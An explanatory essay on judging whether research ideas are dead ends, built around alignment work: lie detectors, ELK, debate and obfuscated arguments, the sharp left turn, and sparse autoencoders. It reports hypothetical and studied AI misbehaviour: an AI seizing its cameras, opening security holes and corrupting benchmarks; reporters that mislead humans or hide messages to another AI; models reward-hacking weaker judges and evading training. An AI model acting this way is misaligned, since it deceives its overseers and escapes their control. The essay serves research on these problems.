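# Telling researchers whether an idea is a dead end or promising but incomplete

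## The reviewer's decision and the two ways to get it wrong

Researchers often ask reviewers, who here include journal referees, grant panellists and commenters on research forums, to judge unfinished ideas. Nearly every unfinished idea has a flaw somewhere, so a reviewer who finds one still has to decide whether the idea is a dead end or promising but incomplete. An idea is a dead end if further work on it probably won't be worth the effort, and promising but incomplete if further work probably will be, even though nobody has yet established its central claim. This decision comes up in every science. It is especially awkward in AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because alignment researchers often propose methods for systems that nobody has built yet.

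In an invented proposal from that field, a researcher wants to build a lie detector for a language model. This small program would read the model's internal activity and flag answers that the model represents as false. To train it, the researcher collects thousands of statements that people have marked true or false. Two reviewers notice the same flaw. Popular belief matches the truth on every statement in the collection, so the detector could learn to track popular belief. It would then miss the falsehoods that people cannot catch themselves.

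The first reviewer writes that the detector cannot distinguish truth from popular belief and that the method therefore fails, so the researcher drops the project. The second reviewer identifies the same problem but limits the conclusion to these data, and suggests adding a few hundred questions on which most people are wrong and experts know the answer. The second reviewer recommends stopping if the detector's output still matches the popular answer on those questions. The researcher spends a month running this test.

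Both reviewers described the flaw correctly, and the first may turn out to be right about the method. But only the second gave the researcher a way to find out whether the method was a dead end or promising but incomplete.

### Fatal flaws, fixable flaws and downstream problems

The reviewer's decision depends on the core claim, the statement that must be true for the idea to be worth having. The lie detector's core claim is that a detector trained on questions people can check will also work on questions they cannot. A flaw is fatal if it defeats the core claim and no known change to the idea would remove it, and fixable if some change would remove it while leaving the core claim intact.

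The missing popular errors look fixable, since the researcher can add them. Suppose, though, that the first reviewer had also argued that the same problem arises with expert belief, because on any question experts can answer, the truth coincides with what experts believe, so more data of this sort can never separate the two. If that argument is sound, and nobody knows another way to separate them, the flaw is fatal. The word "known" makes this verdict provisional, because somebody may find a way next year. The condition about the core claim rules out repairs that leave the idea with little value. For example, the researcher could escape the objection by using the detector only on questions people can already check, but then hardly anyone would want it.

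A downstream problem is a difficulty in a later step that matters only if the core claim holds. For example, running the detector on every answer might double the cost of operating the model. That problem is real, but it is a poor reason to skip the month's test, because the cost won't matter if the detector doesn't work.

It also matters what the verdict is about. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026), a philosophical introduction to how scientists choose what to work on, lists theories, models, projects, questions, experiments and whole research programmes among the things philosophers have tried to appraise. Reviewers mostly judge papers, proposals and directions. For a paper, they ask whether the evidence supports the claims; for a proposal, whether these people should do this work at this price; and for a direction, whether anybody should pursue it. A botched experiment can sink a paper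 without counting against the direction. Fischer also cites a distinction by Dunja Šešelja and colleagues between a general view of what would benefit a science and an instruction to a particular scientist. Fischer thinks climate research is eminently worth pursuing but, as a philosopher, is not the right person to do it. A reviewer can likewise think that a direction is worth pursuing but that the applicant is not the right person to pursue it. If the rejection doesn't say so, it will read as a verdict on the whole direction.

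### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

In 1977, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan separated the question of whether to accept a theory from the question of whether to pursue it, two questions that reviewers still confuse. Accepting a theory means treating it "as if it were true", while pursuing it means working on it, which can be reasonable without believing it. Laudan wanted to explain how new theories get started. A new theory has nearly always passed fewer tests than its established rival, so if scientists worked only on what they had most reason to believe, they would never gather the evidence a new theory needs.

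Researchers can have good reason to accept an idea or to pursue it without having good reason to do both. Fischer gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robert Warren's early theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, which deserved work at a time when much of the research favoured the rival acid theory. By contrast, mathematicians had every reason to accept David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants but little left to pursue, because it solved a long-standing problem and so ended a research programme.

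The reasons for pursuing a theory differ from the reasons for accepting it. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that merely lowering the standard for acceptance would still send everyone to the best-established theory. Fleisher, in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, calls the reasons for pursuit "promise reasons". They include that a theory is testable, suggests new experiments and comes with useful tools for thinking, none of which is evidence that it is true. On Laudan's view, a theory with serious known problems can still be worth pursuing if it has the resources to solve problems that would otherwise stay unsolved.

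Laudan judged whether a line of research was worth pursuing by how quickly it had recently been solving problems. This test is of little use for a new proposal, which has no record, and it can mislead about an old one, because an abandoned direction makes no progress, whatever its merits. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that general relativity would have failed the test for about three decades after 1925.

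"You have not shown that this works" is a reason not to accept an idea. It applies to every proposal, so a reviewer cannot use it to identify dead ends.

### Criticising a pursuit

A good criticism of a pursuit identifies a norm that the pursuit breaks, rather than a lack of proof. In *Sins of Inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2021) treat research as asking and answering questions, both of which are governed by norms. According to Fischer, these norms take two forms. An obligation requires some scientists with the right capabilities to pursue a question if it has a certain attractive feature. A prohibition forbids all scientists from pursuing a question if it has a certain "bug", such as unnecessary suffering of laboratory animals. Both kinds of norm give way to weightier considerations.

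A prohibition applies to every scientist, so a reviewer who invokes one has to find a defect in the question itself. The first reviewer of the lie detector found a defect in a data set but wrote as though it were a defect in the question. An objection that the applicants lack the skills or the computers concerns only who should do the work, so someone better equipped could still pursue the question.

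But most projects have both attractive features and bugs, and Duerr and Fischer object that a list of obligations and prohibitions doesn't explain how to weigh the features against the bugs, or how to choose between rival projects. They would also judge projects by the resources required rather than by current capabilities. If nobody can yet tackle a question, they would consider what it would take to learn how. Following the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, they propose comparing what a pursuit will probably yield with what it will consume.

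### A simple rule for continuing

Fischer writes the worth of pursuing a project as its expected gain in knowledge minus its cost. If success brings a gain and failure brings nothing, this reduces to a rule that fits on one line:

continue if p × V > C

Here p is the chance that researchers solve every remaining problem, V is the value of success, and C is the cost of the work still to be done, not counting past spending.

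Suppose a working lie detector would be worth 20 years of one researcher's time to a funder, and finishing the project would take 5 such years. The project is then worth continuing if p, its chance of success, exceeds 5/20, or 0.25. If the remaining problems are independent, p is the product of the chances of solving each one.

| Remaining problems | Chance of solving each | p | p × V | Verdict at C = 5 |
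|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 0.33 | 6.6 | Continue |
| 6 | 80% | 0.26 | 5.2 | Continue |
| 7 | 80% | 0.21 | 4.2 | Stop |
| 10 | 80% | 0.11 | 2.1 | Stop |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 1.0 | Stop |

The last row is the familiar case of a single obstacle that almost certainly can't be overcome. The row above it shows that fixable flaws can also add up to a dead end, which is easier to miss. Each of the ten problems is probably fixable, so a reviewer who considered them one at a time would approve them all, yet the project has only about one chance in nine of succeeding. Downstream problems count too, since the funder gets nothing from a working detector that nobody can afford to run.

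The numbers should be treated with some caution. If the chance of solving each problem is 90% rather than 80%, the ten-problem project has p = 0.35, which favours continuing, and few reviewers could tell 80% from 90%. The assumption that the problems are independent matters as much. If solving one of the ten would solve them all, p rises to 0.8 with the original 80% chance. Fischer doubts that anyone can do such calculations exactly, because they require a common unit for knowledge and cost and a complete list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. This is hardest in foundational research. The rule is more useful for showing which estimate two reviewers disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

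It also leaves out what people learn from failure, which is its largest omission. If a failed project is worth F, the condition becomes p × V + (1 − p) × F > C, and the ten-problem project is worth continuing once F exceeds about 3.2, roughly a sixth of the value of success. Sometimes F is nearly as large as V. Duerr and Fischer cite the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or excluded it. They also count by-products, such as a better measuring technique, that a project can yield even if its main idea fails. A failure is worth much less if the author can't say why it happened. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, asks for counterexamples and for attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can state.

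The rule also assumes that the researchers do the whole project whatever happens. Often they can test the worst problem first. Suppose half a researcher-year would settle the problem with the 5% chance, and the other 4.5 years are needed only if the answer is favourable. The expected work drops from 5 researcher-years to about 0.7, below the expected value of 1, so the test is worth running even though committing to the full project in advance was not. The second reviewer's month of extra questions followed the same logic. Finally, the rule considers one project at a time, so a project that passes may still not be the best use of the researchers' time.

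### Who pays for each error

A reviewer can go wrong by ending a direction that was worth pursuing further (premature abandonment) or by keeping people on a dead end (pursuing too long).

The two mistakes harm different people. When researchers pursue a dead end, they lose years of their careers, the funder loses money, and other applicants' projects go unfunded, though those applicants seldom learn why. When researchers abandon a good direction, they lose the project, but the field and the people who would have used the result lose more, without knowing it. Neither mistake does the reviewer much harm, but only a funded failure leaves a record with names on it. A reviewer who mainly wants to avoid embarrassment therefore has some reason to lean towards rejection.

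A project's outcome is weak evidence that the reviewer made either error. Fischer distinguishes how worthwhile people could judge a pursuit to be beforehand from how worthwhile it proved once the results were in, and a reviewer is responsible only for the first. The five-problem project deserved to continue, even though it will fail two times in three. A developer who relies on an unsound safety method is making a mistake about acceptance, which is different from pursuing the method too long. A reviewer can oppose using a method while wanting more research on it.

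### Who reviews alignment ideas

In alignment, these verdicts come from several places. Many ideas first appear as posts on the Alignment Forum and similar sites. Comments there arrive fast, but the founders of the Alignment Journal think only the most popular work gets deep expert scrutiny. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the opening post of the company's alignment blog, invites feedback on ideas its researchers are still exploring. Machine learning conferences review more formally, though the journal's founders complain of rushed reviewers and a bias towards short-term gains in what models can do. In prize contests, a small panel of judges has decided. Funders decide before the work exists: UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, with total funding of £27 million. The newest venue is the journal, which MacKinlay, Murfet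 and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced in October was open for submissions. It pays its reviewers and prints a review summary with every paper, because a bare accept or reject leaves out most of what the reviewers found.

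## Judging an objection made by argument

The two reviewers of the lie detector objected to it before anyone had built one, so they could only reason about what a program could learn from those statements. Much criticism of alignment ideas has to take this form. Such an objection can be as conclusive as a proof, or it can be a vague worry that the idea's author has no way to answer, and it is hard to tell which on a first reading.

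A reviewer can find out in five steps:

1. State the core claim in terms the author would accept.
2. Describe a counterexample, meaning a specific case in which the method fails.
3. Check that the case contradicts neither itself nor anything people know about the world.
4. Try to repair the method so that it handles the case.
5. If no repair works, ask whether the case defeats only this version of the method or every method like it.

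The first reviewer of the lie detector described a counterexample but didn't try to repair the detector, while the second reviewer did. If the argument about expert belief is sound, it rules out every detector that learns only from answers experts can supply.

### Three methods and how each one fails

Paul Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, describes a method with nearly the same steps. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work, alternates between thinking of an alignment algorithm and thinking of a story in which it fails. He most wants to exclude an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rules out an algorithm if he can tell any plausible story in which it produces such an AI, or in which it makes the AI uncompetitive with systems built without it. He counts a story as plausible, even if it is unlikely,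 when he sees no contradiction between it and what he knows about the world.

He uses such a strict test for practical reasons. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often faster than working out how it would behave in practice. And if no one can think of such a story, the algorithm has a good chance of working even if nobody can predict what future AI will look like. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that passes this test at 25–50%.

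Christiano's simplest example relies on human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after each action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI then searches for plans whose videos would get high ratings. His counterexample is a plan that takes over the cameras. If the AI's model of the world is better than the raters', some plans will give the AI influence in ways that its model represents but no rater could notice. The AI can use that influence to make the cameras show false scenes. These can look better than any real outcome, so the search selects a plan that produces them.

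He checks the story by adding detail. The AI might change configuration files in a way that opens security holes nobody understands, then send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Perhaps its job was to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. The longer story is consistent with everything he knows. He thinks this kind of failure is pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and that is enough for him to look for another algorithm.

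Raters can miss the consequences of a plan, and iterated amplification is an attempt to fix this by giving them help from AI. A person answers a hard question with several copies of an AI assistant, each of which handles a smaller piece of it. Developers train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with the better assistant.

The counterexample concerns knowledge that nobody can break into pieces. Suppose the AI learned physics from a huge number of videos, through a training process that searched many possible models of the world. That search was far more complex than anything the finished AI can do when it answers a question, and its intermediate results are too numerous to store, so assistants seem unable to divide up the work of finding the model. Yet the model makes valuable predictions about things no camera shows, such as what code a computer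 is running. Developers who refuse to use these predictions fall behind their competitors, but those who use them face the original problem again, because a plan could hack the cameras through events off screen. The counterexample doesn't depend on how the assistants divide the work, so Christiano directs it at the whole family of methods that use AI assistants to evaluate AI, including debate, which is discussed below.

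Imitative generalization responds to that objection by searching for a model that people can understand, find plausible and use to predict the videos, instead of accepting whatever model predicts them best. In Christiano's stranger story against it, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads the camera data off the simulation. A person who wants to predict the video then needs all the facts about atoms. Any further statement about how the atoms relate to people or objects makes the model less probable at the outset without improving its predictions, so nothing in the search favors including the facts people wanted.

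This time the consistency check found a contradiction, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. Christiano then found a version without the contradiction, in which the AI reasons roughly about some parts of the world but still uses concepts that are more basic than human ones, or simply alien, and the difficulty came back. A counterexample can have a fixable flaw too, so an author who finds a contradiction in a reviewer's case shouldn't assume that the objection has gone away. Christiano concluded only that the story breaks the most obvious versions of imitative generalization.

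All three verdicts depend on an unusually demanding core claim, that the algorithm works in every plausible situation. A single counterexample refutes that claim, but not the claim that a method makes today's systems safer on average. Christiano wanted applied work to continue in parallel, and thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. A reviewer who uses his method has to check which kind of claim the author made.

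### When a failure story should end the work

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the method but asked in the comments how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to go back to looking for algorithms. He gave the example that amplification seems to struggle when the task is to translate between two languages using people who know only one of them. Critics, probably including Christiano, had raised this case around 2016. Shah thought the later story about off-screen events was mostly a clearer and more general statement of the same objection, so he wanted to know what had changed.

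Christiano answered that he treats a failure story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. By that standard, amplification had probably always had failure stories, but his view of what a solution would look like had changed. Until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients, though he saw no clean line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it. Some of the delay had more ordinary causes. He had moved to applied work in 2016, and so many parts of the scheme looked possibly broken that he couldn't give each the attention it deserved. Geoffrey Irving, a colleague who had helped invent debate, was never as worried, partly because he wanted something that worked well enough in practice rather than in the worst case.

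Shah didn't get a threshold separating amplification from its successor, and perhaps there isn't one. Without one, "amplification is a dead end" is too vague to act on. A reviewer can instead name the assumption that the counterexample refutes, which here is that people can check whatever an AI has learned by splitting it into pieces. Authors can then keep the rest of the method, whatever they call the result, much as imitative generalization kept the AI assistants and changed the search.

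### A contest decided by counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a public contest that worked this way. The problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is to train an AI to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer, even if people cannot check it. In the standard example, a camera is pointed at a diamond, and one model, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

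Suppose a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a fake picture. A reporter that directly translates the information inside the predictor will answer that the diamond is gone. A reporter that simulates a human viewer will answer that the diamond is safe, because somebody watching the video would believe that. The two reporters agree on every question that people can answer correctly, so training on those questions cannot separate them, and the lie detector had the same flaw.

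The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples that had defeated earlier ideas. Entrants had to propose a training strategy that handled every listed case, so that the judges would need a new counterexample to break it, or argue that some of the cases were impossible or inconsistent with each other. They didn't have to solve ELK. If several entries were similar, the organisers could publish a counterexample to them, which later entries also had to handle. The organisers also promised to try to reply to rough outlines with a grade, from "This qualifies" down to "This definitely doesn't qualify". One of the grades in between included the issue the author needed to address.

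The contest drew 197 proposals. The judges awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the advertised maximum of $50,000. Instead of ranking the entries, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorted about 90% of them into families according to the counterexample that defeats each. Five of the families give the flavour:

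| Strategy | Case that defeats it | Best award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary with the state of the world | The reporter picks at random among the worlds that fit the video | Honourable mention |
| Reject reporters that would help predict what people believe | The reporter simulates a human viewer in scrambled form, which nobody can adapt to other uses | Honourable mention |
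| Reward reporters whose answers are useful to another AI | The reporter hides messages to that AI in its answers | Prize, if simple hiding places are closed |
| Require similar answers about similar worlds | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" changes everything | Prize |
| Compress the predictor's state so that it no longer reveals what people will believe | The best compression itself simulates a human viewer | Prize |

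The entries that used another AI went through the most rounds of objection and revision. They rewarded the reporter for answers that help a second AI, because true answers are useful. But the reporter could also help by packing information into its choice of words, or into arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. Entrants responded by simplifying the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. The judges then needed a harder case, in which the reporter encodes its message by choosing an entire imagined world. For example, it might invent events on the far side of the moon, which no other answer constrains. Excluding questions about the moon wouldn't solve the problem, because many relevant facts are just as unconstrained whenever somebody may have tampered with the cameras.

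An entrant can learn from results in this form which case the next version has to handle, and often what the obvious repair is and why it falls short. The size of the award also roughly indicated how much a critic had to assume to break the proposal. The judges gave only an honourable mention if they could break it with a case already on the list or with one they thought was nearly always available. They gave a prize if they had to make a further pessimistic assumption about the world.

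The organisers warned that failing to win wasn't a consistent signal about an idea's value, since many interesting ideas didn't meet the condition for a prize. They also admitted that their standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. An entrant told only that they hadn't won would therefore have learned very little about whether their idea was promising.

### How much an improbable case should count

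The contest let a single counterexample defeat a proposal, however unlikely that counterexample was. One contestant later objected that it would be more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the contest's method, offers a way to do this. It treats the exchange as a cooperative game in which a Builder makes proposals and a Breaker looks for counterexamples. If the Builder claims only that a plan will probably work, the Breaker still looks for counterexamples, but the Builder can answer an improbable one by stating an assumption that rules it out. Both players can then consider how likely the assumption is to hold. They should also check whether the counterexample is one of many. If a plan has 20 independent ways to fail, each with a 5% chance of happening, any one of them matters little on its own, but the plan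 has only about a 36% chance of avoiding them all.

A commenter on the essay thought the game would still go wrong in practice. Each speculative danger rules out some proposals, and after enough rounds the researchers are left with a few contorted solutions that have lost touch with the real problem. The commenter's example was an AI trained by imitation and then rewarded for approaching diamonds. A Breaker will point out that the AI might learn to pursue the reward signal instead of diamonds, and many people would conclude that simple reward training is hopeless. The commenter would rather ask which training conditions lead to each outcome, a question researchers can start to investigate now. The essay's author replied that the Builder can make that argument within the game, and that researchers can return to options they have set aside. If people treat every counterexample as decisive,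 they may be playing the game badly.

Both may be right, since the game permits a defence that players might seldom use. The distinction between accepting an idea and pursuing it explains much of the remaining disagreement. A 5% chance of catastrophic failure is an excellent reason not to rely on a safety method, but it is little reason to stop studying it, particularly if the study would show whether the 5% estimate is accurate.

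The essay also advises the Breaker to look for a case that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. If the best objection anyone can find is a fiddly technical one, that is usually a good sign, because it suggests that the Breaker finds the informal plan plausible. But sometimes a Breaker feels that the whole plan is doomed and can only find technical faults. The Breaker should then tell the author about both the faults and the larger doubt.

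### A flaw in debate that resisted repair

AI safety via debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, has been through this whole process. Two AIs argue about the answer to a question and a person judges. Either debater can narrow the debate to a disputed part of the other's argument, then to a part of that part, until what remains is simple enough for the person to judge. The core claim is that a judge can trust an argument that is far too long to read, because the opposing debater would have attacked any flaw in it.

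Beth Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the idea with human debaters and judges, and found a series of flaws that could be fixed without changing the core claim. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, so the researchers required explicit claims and objections. They also made ambiguous statements and chose the convenient meaning later, so the researchers let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which wouldn't know how the debate had continued. Some debates could loop for ever, so the researchers deducted a little from debaters' scores for choosing the next topic.

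Then they found a flaw they couldn't fix, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere, without either debater knowing where. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of smaller primes. The honest debater shows that the number is composite with a test that doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore has none. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors that nobody can feasibly work out. The honest debater's best reply is that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

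They say this case isn't realistic enough to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to factor the number. They therefore looked for cases where the honest debater couldn't give this reply, and found that they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After many rounds, a debater defending a false answer has probably made several false claims without knowing which they are. A judge can't detect this from the argument's length, because honest arguments about physics can also be long and depend on every step.

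Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier. The new finding in 2020 was that people could do this often, and in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem also limited amplification, but they didn't call either method a dead end. Judges could still trust arguments that were short enough to search, or robust enough to fail only if they contained many mistakes. But many important decisions seemed to have no such argument to support them.

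### A repair that depends on stability

Five years later, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol in which nobody has to find the hidden mistake. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right, and the process repeats on that sub-claim. The judge checks whether each new set of estimates is consistent with the one before, and at the end rules directly on the last sub-claim. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors and loses points for wrong predictions.

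If the prover has hidden a mistake that neither AI can locate, the estimator can spread its doubt over the sub-claims. An efficient estimator can provably choose probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. The prover's guesses about errors are then no better than coin flips, so its expected reward for lying is close to zero. An honest prover can guarantee a positive reward.

That guarantee for honest provers holds only if their arguments are stable, meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims. Arguments from many independent pieces of evidence can be stable. An argument that needs every step to be correct generally can't, because small errors add up. When an argument is unstable, the protocol returns no answer rather than endorsing a falsehood, so the assumption matters for usefulness rather than safety, as Buhl, Pfau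 and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It was still an open question whether most important questions have stable arguments.

Barnes commented that the technical work in the announcement was impressive, but she didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case, asked why, since most people who knew of the problem might reasonably see the result as significant. Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post, and that she had always seen the problem as how to recognise good arguments. A judge can already avoid being misled by false arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also excludes many true ones.

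Writing down the core claim makes their disagreement easier to follow. In 2020 the aim was to learn anything a model knows. The new protocol secures a narrower claim, about things for which the model can give a stable argument. This repairs debate as a way to avoid rewarding lies, but only partly repairs it as a way to get at everything a model knows. Barnes saw two remaining hopes. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or researchers might find a protocol that detects when the debaters could locate a flaw if there were one.

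### Where debate stands in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) showed how much this family of protocols can achieve. Its protocol is simpler. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Her opponent, Bob, then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a sub-claim at random, with suitable probabilities, for the next round.

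Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive are not, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. But if she says 50 support it, one miscounted paper could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol makes Alice lose if she relies on an argument like the second one.

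The authors measure sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If the argument has d layers, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three layers, that is 1 in 64, so 300 runs would expose the false claim about 99% of the time. Checking every sub-claim at the bottom would mean looking at 99³, or about 970,000. For an argument in which all 99 steps must hold, ρ is 99 and debate no longer reduces the amount of checking.

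They also proved that no protocol of this kind can do better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can question but not look inside. All earlier theoretical work on debate had made that assumption. The proof gives an unusually complete answer to whether the objection defeats one version or the whole family. Sensitive arguments defeat every protocol of this kind that keeps the assumption, and a researcher who wants to go further knows what has to change. Li and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption or using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

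Experimental results are more encouraging, though for the more modest claim that a critic's arguments can help a weaker model judge a stronger one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge only graded the answers, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and accuracy fell even as the grades rose. Adding a critic that argued against each answer largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures.

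In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved that but cut off some useful explanation. The debates also consisted of only a solution, a criticism and at most a rebuttal. They can show that criticism helps a weak judge, but they hardly test the long, branching arguments in which obfuscation arises. Irving had similarly complained in 2025 that follow-up experiments were too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

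It is also unclear who should judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) controlled for what judges believed beforehand and found that debate helped the human judges but not the AI ones. This casts doubt on training schemes that use a weaker AI as the judge in place of a person, though Kenton and colleagues got useful training from one.

The objection from Christiano's story about amplification still stands. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned about the world, and that theories of debate should therefore focus on learning. A protocol for checking chains of reasoning doesn't obviously help with knowledge that didn't come from one. Buhl and colleagues also list several things a developer would need before relying on debate,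 including evidence that a model isn't avoiding good strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. They didn't think anyone could yet use debate to make a strong case that a system is safe. Debate is therefore promising but incomplete, and the cases where it cannot work in its current form are well understood.

### Objections without a concrete case

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Nate Soares raised essentially the same objection to more than a dozen plans. Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He asked whether each plan, if it succeeded, would help with that problem, and concluded that most would not.

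For ELK, Soares gave two reasons. The AI might gain its new abilities from something other than the training process, much as human technology built up through culture rather than genes, so developers might have no easy way to correct it. Its concepts might also change so quickly that the reporter could no longer interpret them. He was more favorable to John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that the world determines which concepts are useful to any mind. He doubted it would succeed but thought it at least attacked the central problem. His main complaint was that hardly anyone in the field was trying to solve the problem he thought mattered most, and he feared the field would fail as a result.

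Christiano replied in the comments that researchers should work on the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely, and shouldn't become too pessimistic about a direction until they can see fairly concretely where it is stuck. Soares had talked about new ways for an AI to gain abilities, but Christiano thought he had said little about why existing methods couldn't cope with them. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center wrote down specific mechanisms, such as learning by trial and error after deployment, and asked whether a given alignment method would keep working alongside each one. They added any gap to a list of problems. Christiano guessed that Soares would feel he had already been concrete enough, and thought this might be their most serious disagreement.

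Wentworth answered, in a summary he admitted was uncharitable, that Christiano was assuming the problem could be put into a faithful concrete form without much difficulty. Whenever that step was the hard part, Wentworth argued, Christiano's approach would automatically fail. Christiano replied that he was asking for examples of the difficulty, an account of how it makes particular approaches fail, and a willingness to revise the picture if the account turned out to be wrong, none of which had to be formal. He would have been more sympathetic if Soares had first examined many plausible approaches, found that they failed, and then introduced the sharp left turn to explain what the failures had in common. Another commenter saw the opposite danger in Wentworth's position, that researchers could spend any amount of time trying to pin down a problem that doesn't exist.

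The thread also shows how a critic who hurries past the core claim can misjudge a proposal. Soares wrote most of his post as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of their proposals. Several people replied that he had. A commenter writing as one of the ELK researchers said that they explicitly did not plan to rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because it might not know. A researcher who had worked on truthful AI said he had never seen truthfulness training as a plan to solve the central problems. Wentworth said he had hardly worked on the project Soares described as his main focus. These corrections don't refute the argument about the sharp left turn, but they mean that some of Soares's verdicts were about plans nobody held.

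Wentworth's point still has some historical support. The worries about translation and debate both circulated for years before anyone worked them out properly, and both turned out to be serious. A reviewer with only a vague objection may therefore be right, and can reasonably lower their estimate of a project's chances. But the author can't fix a method to handle a case that nobody has described, and a funder can't tell whether the same doubt applies to the alternatives. Until someone builds the case, the objection is a reason to look for one, perhaps before spending much on the project, but it isn't enough to call the direction a dead end.

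## Judging a failed experiment

Once somebody has built a method, a reviewer can look at how it performs instead of imagining how it might fail. But a negative result, where the expected effect does not appear, has three common explanations. The idea may be wrong, the researchers may have built a poor version of a good idea, or the test may not have suited the idea, so that even a perfect version would have failed.

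Suppose the researcher runs the month's test and the lie detector gives the popular answer to nearly every new question. If nothing inside the model separates truth from popular belief, the researcher should stop. If something does, but the researcher read the wrong layer of the network or collected too few examples, the researcher should build a better detector. If the model shares the popular mistakes, even a detector that accurately reported the model's beliefs would give the popular answer, so the researcher should find questions that the model is known to get right.

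Researchers rarely know whether a failed experiment means an idea is a dead end or promising but incomplete. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have argued for almost two years about which is true of sparse autoencoders, one of their tools.

### What sparse autoencoders were supposed to do

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes the list at every layer. Many of these numbers come from individual units called neurons, and early attempts to interpret neurons one at a time went badly. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that when a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, it represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. They called this superposition.

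A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unpack them. Leaving out a constant term, it rewrites a list of activations x as a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern the autoencoder has learned, and each w measures how strongly that pattern is present. The autoencoder may have sixteen thousand to a million patterns, but nearly all the weights are zero for any given piece of text. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately from few patterns, without anyone specifying the patterns in advance. Researchers hoped that each pattern, or latent, would match one concept that people can understand.

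Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's latents against one. They mostly graded autoencoders on how accurately they reproduced the model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out that this score is easy to improve without understanding the model any better. They wanted to see autoencoders help with a real task where success is hard to fake.

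### DeepMind's test

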